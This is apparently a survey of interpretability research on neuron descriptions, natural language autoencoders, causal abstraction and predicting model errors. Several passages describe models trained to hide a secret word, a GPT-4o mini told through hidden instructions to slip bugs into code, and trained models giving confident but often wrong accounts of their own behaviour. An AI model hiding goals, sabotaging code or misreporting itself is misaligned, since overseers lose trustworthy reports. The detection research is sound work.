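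Only 64% of the words that fit a description activated its neuron, and only 50% of the words that activated a neuron fit its description. The neuron for "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The neuron for "color-related words" did not respond to "magenta". Among these 300 neurons, higher simulation scores did not mean more accurate descriptions (the correlation was −0.1).

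Vague wording was part of the trouble. More than 30% of all descriptions contained the phrase "related to", and it's hard to say whether "pizza and related food items" includes mozzarella. Huang and colleagues suggest writing descriptions in a programming language instead, which would at least make clear what a description predicts.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons had the effects their descriptions implied. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL should continue with "2024". If some neurons carry the year, then replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They ran these swaps for numbers, verbs, expressions of time and locations. They chose the neurons by GPT-4's scores, at random, or by how closely their activity on the test inputs followed the concept.

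Except on tasks involving numbers, the neurons that GPT-4 had linked to a concept affected the answer no more than random neurons did. Neurons chosen by their activity affected it far more on every task, so the descriptions had missed neurons that were more relevant. But Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. Even an accurate description of what activates one neuron may therefore reveal little about the model's behaviour, because the effect comes from hundreds of neurons together.

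OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that knowing when a neuron is active does not show what effect it has. A neuron that is active on full stops, for example, could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences.

### Describing effects on the output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, instead described components by their effect on a model's output. They studied neurons and sparse autoencoder features, which are learned directions in a network's activity. One method multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activity into logits, and lists the words whose logits the feature raises or lowers most. Another amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 short texts and records which words' logits change. GPT-4o mini then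 turns either list into a description.

One feature was active on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promoted words about war. Either fact alone would be misleading, but together they suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues separately tested how well a description fit a feature's inputs and its outputs. For inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group produced more activity on average. For outputs, they amplified the feature and two random ones, one at a time, while the model wrote text, and a judge had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description.

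Descriptions based on activating text usually did better on the input test, and descriptions based on effects did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 points. Combining all three sources beat any one of them on both tests, except that a more elaborate input-based method remained the best at predicting what activates neurons in a Llama model.

In a sample of 100 features whose input and output descriptions had both passed, the researchers judged the two descriptions similar for 41%. For 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description. For the other 13%, the two had no clear connection.

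A feature's effects on a model's output can also help researchers find inputs that activate it. Up to 29% of the features in some of these autoencoders looked "dead" because no text in a large collection had activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts using the words that these features promoted or suppressed. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from the MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts contained a single word after the start-of-text marker.

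These methods can describe only what a vocabulary can express, so they may fail for a feature that tracks position in a sentence. The output test holds a feature at an artificially high strength throughout a text, so it shows what the feature can make the model do, which may differ from what the feature does at its usual strength.

### Agents that study real circuits

In *FIND*, agents experimented on functions whose behaviour was known to the researchers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the components of six published circuits, including the one that GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name, and asked what each component did. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. It could look at attention patterns, patch in activity from other prompts, and see which words a component's output favoured. It also wrote its own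 test sentences, such as one in which a company sends a client a proposal, to check whether one head responded specifically to people.

GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to the ones that human researchers had published. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model did when given a fixed set of results and asked to answer in one go, even though the agent used an average of 14 tool calls per component.

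Agreement with the published answers is weak evidence of good research, because the agent may have learned them in training. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name circuit, it listed the heads and their roles without running any experiments. During the study, it had never mentioned recognising the task and had mostly avoided the original paper's terms. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude could guess something close to the published explanation.

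To separate recall from investigation, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results for the name circuit:

result = (1 − α) · original + α · scrambled

A system that relied only on memory would do equally well at any α. Both versions' accuracy fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7, so both were using the evidence. Below 0.7 accuracy hardly changed, which could mean either that the systems filled gaps in the evidence from memory or that the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

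Published answers can be wrong too. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 of the model Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but on 150 passages of ordinary text, it gave its highest attention to the previous word only 42% of the time. An agent graded against this label would have lost points for correctly rejecting it.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swap the weights that decide where a head attends, and separately the weights that decide what it copies, and define the distance between two heads as

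d = ½ · (√JSD_attend + √JSD_copy)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much a swap changes the predicted next-word probabilities. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. On a scale from −1 to 1, the researchers' published groups for the name circuit scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, the one-shot system's averaged −0.08 and random groups averaged −0.28. The best one-shot attempt also reached 0.21, so the test could help choose among repeated attempts. But it checks only which heads belong together, not whether the groups are described correctly.

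### Training models to put activations into words

Researchers have also trained language models to take another model's activity directly as input. These models usually describe the whole pattern of activity at one or more words, not a single neuron or head.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations. They put a recorded activation v into the oracle's own activity h at a placeholder in the question:

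h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h, then adds it. The oracle trained on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about a model's hidden instructions, answered yes/no questions about texts, and predicted the words before or after the activation. The researchers then tested it on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The word appeared nowhere in the text, and the oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model.

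However, an oracle's answer can depend on how the question is worded. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewording changed their own oracles' scores by up to 10 points. A question can also suggest an answer that the oracle then gives.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore developed a method without questions. In a natural language autoencoder, a verbaliser turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of text, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild h from that text alone. Training minimises the average of

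‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The trained systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Both models first learn from ordinary summaries of the text. Without this step, some early runs gradually began producing gibberish, even as reconstruction improved.

The descriptions have nevertheless led to discoveries that researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

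Researchers can also edit a description to try to change what the model does. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones. They rebuilt activations from the old and new texts and added the difference between the two to the model's activity. The model then ended the line with words like "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time.

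*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the difference in activity between an original model and a version trained to hide a secret word. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models tested.

### Text that identifies an activation without explaining it

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions for several neighbouring words. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

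In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the criterion itself is flawed, because a text can identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Suppose the verbaliser writes "a passage about a king" for every activation of type A and "a passage about a queen" for every one of type B. The reconstructor can learn to rebuild both perfectly, even if none of the passages mentions royalty.

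Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. Neither change made reconstruction much worse, which rules out codes that depend on exact wording, but the king-and-queen code would survive translation.

Two later studies tried to make the descriptions more truthful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. They did this only in a short final phase of training, because doing it throughout had made the text vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the verbaliser against the whole range of activations that fit a text, instead of a single reconstruction. With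 this change, false claims increased less during training.

Descriptions can become less useful even as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several test scores over 500 rounds of training on the model Qwen3-8B. All the scores rose during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing which technique the model was using on a mathematics problem and at dating old books.

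The descriptions brought out information that the model couldn't report when asked. Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate from the text alone, so this kind of test has to suit the model.

Claims about causes have been harder to extract. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the right answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge had to tell from the description whether the mark had caused the mistake. Scores stopped improving after 100 rounds, and none of the changes they tried to the training method helped.

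*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested causal claims more widely, by having predictors judge whether a particular change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. A predictor that could also use one of three tools for reading activations did no better than one that saw only the transcript, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night improving each tool's prompts and settings. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour. But when the change altered the behaviour, descriptions from natural language autoencoders explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour only 0.6% of the time.

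## Predicting whether a language model will answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs

If we know which internal parts a language model uses for a task, we should be able to predict when it will get that task wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues tested this idea on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). They located parts that the model uses when it answers correctly. Then they changed the prompts, for example by adding typos or foreign names, and used the state of those parts to predict whether the answer would be right.

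### Swapping one variable between two inputs

The method starts with a guess about the model's steps, written as a small program. In one task, the model answers questions such as "Does the following item cost between $2 and $6? Item: $4." The program for this task has two intermediate variables, which record whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. It outputs "yes" if both are true.

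The program is a causal abstraction of the network if every change to the network has the same effect as the matching change to the program:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the network after intervention i, and H is the program. The map ω translates the intervention into a change to the program, and τ translates the network's state into values of the program's variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a common language for research on the inner workings of networks.

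Researchers test such a match with interchange interventions, a form of patching in which the program predicts the result. For example, the base input could be the question above, and the source could be the same question about a $9 item. Copying the result of the upper-limit check from the source to the base changes the program's answer from "yes" to "no", but copying the result of the lower-limit check doesn't change it, because a $9 item passes that check too. If a part of the network represents the upper-limit check, copying that part's activity from the source should also change the network's answer to "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the program's.

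A variable may be spread over many neurons, so Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which looks for directions in the network's activity. With a single direction q of length 1, the swap is

r_new = r_base + [q · (r_source − r_base)] · q

If q = (0.6, 0.8), the base activity (5, 0) has a value of 3 along q, and the source activity (0, 10) has a value of 8. The swap adds 5q to the base and gives (8, 4). The result has the source's value along q and otherwise matches the base. Training adjusts the directions so that the swaps produce the program's answers as often as possible. Huang and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly.

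### From a located variable to a prediction

Their first predictor, counterfactual simulation, checks whether a new prompt has given the variable a usable value. In the task of picking the right name, the variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name mentioned. Suppose a new prompt mentions Mary and John, then John again, so the value should be "first". The researchers copy the variable's activity into a prompt that the model is known to answer correctly, where the right answer is the second name, Tom. If the model now answers with the first name, Anna, the copied value worked. They repeat this with k such prompts:

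score = (1/k) · (number of swaps that give the program's answer)

A score near 1 predicts that the model will answer the new prompt correctly. The method works without examples of wrong answers but takes k extra runs per prompt.

The second predictor, value probing, avoids the extra runs. It uses a linear classifier, trained on prompts the model answered correctly, to read the variable's value from the located directions. The score for a new prompt is the probability the classifier assigns to the most likely value. If the classifier gives "first" a probability of 0.55 and "second" 0.45, the activity lies near the boundary between them, and the model is more likely to be wrong.

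### Scores on familiar and changed prompts

Huang and colleagues used five tasks, which involved prices, names, matching cities to countries, multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction to pretend not to know about Harry Potter. For the exam questions, their program covered only how the model selects an option, not how it works out the answer to a law or algebra question.

The model had answered half the prompts in each test set correctly and half incorrectly. The score is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so random guessing scores 0.5. One baseline was the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its own words. Another was a probe trained to distinguish correct from incorrect answers using the model's activity at the end of the prompt, whether or not the model used that activity for the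 task.

On familiar prompts, the located variables had no consistent advantage. On names, counterfactual simulation scored 0.999, confidence 0.935 and the probe 0.822. On prices, the probe was better, with 0.955 against 0.907. The differences were larger after the prompts changed. The table shows seven of the ten changes and, for each, the best of four versions of the confidence score.

| Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
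|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | >0.99 | 0.61 |
| Cities: another language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Cities: unusual examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Exams: distracting extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
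| Harry Potter: reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. Value probing was much less reliable, so locating the right variable did not guarantee a good prediction.

The city task shows most clearly how confidence fails. Each prompt contained two examples of cities in one country, followed by a question about a city somewhere else. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and both confidence and simulation scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score to 0.74, while simulation stayed at 0.93.

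However, activity that has a causal role in the answer does not always predict whether the answer is correct. Some activity in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes it easily even when it later makes a mistake. The method also requires someone to propose a suitable program, and Huang and colleagues did not run the simulation on a 70-billion-weight model because of the computing it would require.

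### Asking a black box about its answer

Outsiders usually can't swap activity inside a commercial model. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, instead questioned the model after it had answered. They used about 50 yes/no questions, most of them written by GPT-4, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" For each question q_j, they recorded

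z_j = P("yes" | original question, answer, q_j)

They added a few direct measures of confidence, then trained a linear classifier to predict from all these numbers whether the answer was right.

On school mathematics problems, the classifier scored 0.73 for GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, while the best alternative scored 0.55. For the older GPT-3.5, it led by only 0.77 to 0.75. On open-ended questions, the classifier often beat probes with access to the model's internal activity.

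Sam and colleagues also tested classifiers, without retraining them, on a new set of questions or a larger model. The questions in SQuAD are about a given passage, and those in Natural Questions are people's search queries. All the tests across model sizes used SQuAD.

| Trained on → tested on | Follow-up questions | One question about confidence | Agreement among repeated answers | Internal activity |
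|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD → Natural Questions | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Natural Questions → SQuAD | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3, 3 → 8 billion weights | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.46 | – |
| Llama 3, 8 → 70 billion weights | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.53 | – |

The follow-up questions did best each time, but in the second row they beat a single question about confidence by only about one point. The probe on internal activity fell to chance. Huang and colleagues' probe at the end of the prompt also transferred poorly in several tests, so access to a model's internals is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which parts matter.

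These results don't show whether knowledge of a model's internal parts predicts its correctness better than its answers to good questions do, because the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, and neither tested the other's method. Asking questions also explains very little about the model. Sam and colleagues treat the answers as abstract numbers, so a "yes" to "Are your responses free from bias?" can help the classifier even if the answer is false.

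The questions can reveal more than ordinary mistakes. When hidden instructions told GPT-4o mini to slip bugs into its code, a classifier trained on the follow-up answers told the sabotaged version from the normal one every time. If a company doesn't disclose probabilities, users can estimate them by asking each question repeatedly. With n training examples and k repetitions, the error in the classifier's weights shrinks in proportion to

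1/√n + √n/k

so k has to grow faster than √n. In one test, using such estimates lowered the score by less than two points.

### Finding any algorithm in any network

Finding a variable in a network is evidence about the network only if the search could have failed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the search can almost always succeed if there are no limits on how it may transform the network's activity. Distributed alignment search allows only linear transformations, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this restriction.

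The proof relies on two properties of each layer. Different inputs produce different activity there, and for every possible answer there is some activity that leads to it. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Because no two inputs produce the same activity, the activity identifies the input, as a fingerprint identifies a person.
2. A sufficiently flexible map can look up the fingerprint and return whatever value the algorithm's variable would have for that input.
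3. After a swap, the same map run backwards has to turn the new values into activity. It can pick activity that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

The match then comes entirely from the map, and the network could be using a completely different method. The theorem also assumes that the network solves the task, has room for the algorithm's steps and has a countable set of possible inputs. Any language model meets the last condition.

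Sutter and colleagues tested this using reversible neural networks as maps. They used the name task and the same first-or-second variable as Huang and colleagues, in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Models with random weights can't do the task, yet with these maps they gave the algorithm's answer almost every time after a swap. The maps also worked on small trained models that had never learned the task. Linear maps were nearly perfect only on the largest model, after it had finished training.

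The choice of map also affected conclusions about where the variables were. In a small network that compared two pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the variables had become harder to find there. But flexible maps worked almost perfectly in every layer.

The theorem doesn't show that anyone can learn the required map from data. For one algorithm, which started by copying the first input, even the flexible maps stayed near 50% accuracy. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, a map reached 99% accuracy on those 1,000. It probably had enough capacity to memorise the small set but not to learn the complicated rule needed for the large one.

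### Restricting the map

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but reply that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps, and that the purpose of the explanation should determine the class. Any map that works may be enough for controlling a network on a fixed set of inputs, but people usually want to know what the network will do on inputs they haven't tried.

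Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can judge whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can say whether the two judgements agree. If the child has learned a general method, it should also work when arrows replace the faces. A map that fits how the system normally works might give us reason to expect this, unlike one tailored to the old examples. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues' results as evidence that linear maps can support such predictions.

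An experiment that Sutter and colleagues ran themselves supports this reply. They trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another. Even flexible maps failed on a model with random weights, but on the trained model flexible maps still worked perfectly and linear ones worked fairly well. Testing on new names can therefore reveal when a map has only memorised its training data. Huang and colleagues ran a similar test when they switched to Chinese names.

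Nobody has a general rule for choosing the map, though. Some small recurrent networks store sequences in a form that linear maps miss. Linear maps can also be too powerful. In Sutter and colleagues' tests, they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

Even a sensible restriction on what counts as a representation may leave several answers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation using only linear maps of limited size, but notes that more than one map can connect the same two causal models. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a program and a network agree under every matching intervention, that does not show where the network represents each variable. To show this, a researcher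 also has to assign each variable a separate block of the network.

### Whether explanations help an observer predict

Prediction can also test the explanations that language models give of their own answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase design. A predictor sees a question x, the model's answer y and a related question x′, and guesses the model's answer to x′. It then guesses again after reading the explanation e:

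First guess = P(x, y, x′)

Second guess = P(x, y, e, x′)

The first guess is the baseline. Without it, an explanation would get credit for predictions that the observer could have made anyway.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this design to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the questions described a person, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and the related question changed at most two details. Five other language models made the predictions. Explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model being explained. The researchers also calculated how much of the possible improvement this was:

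normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The actual gains were between 11% and 36.5%.

Most of this benefit remained when Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, the largest drop of any family. A plausible reason for an answer apparently helps a predictor whoever writes it, so this part of the benefit does not require a model to have special knowledge of itself. Self-explanations kept a small advantage in all five families, so they do seem to contain some information that an outside model lacks.

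Across the ten models reported individually, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading 6% to 15% of the explanations. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Some wrong predictions are unavoidable because models can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of self-explanations should allow for this, and that asking for an explanation can itself make a model's answers worse. Mayne and colleagues estimated that, for Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have a normalised gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less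 than half of the shortfall from 100%.

The benefit also depends on who is predicting. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used two language models as judges to predict a model's answers to yes/no questions about general knowledge. On follow-up questions with added context, the stronger judge was right 62.7% of the time without an explanation, and the weaker one 40.5%. Scores could fall below 50% because judges could also say that the answer couldn't be inferred. Across all types of follow-up question, explanations written after the answer raised accuracy by an average of 31.5 points for the weaker judge and 15.6 for the stronger, though some of the gain may have come from judges guessing more often. Step-by-step reasoning helped about as much as these explanations. People also predicted GPT-4's answers more accurately with explanations.

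*Would this change your answer?* found no such benefit in its more varied collection of model behaviour. Adding the model's own explanation to the transcript did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained models to give better explanations, but the new explanations helped only the weaker predictors and made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models had learned to make confident claims about which changes would alter their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.
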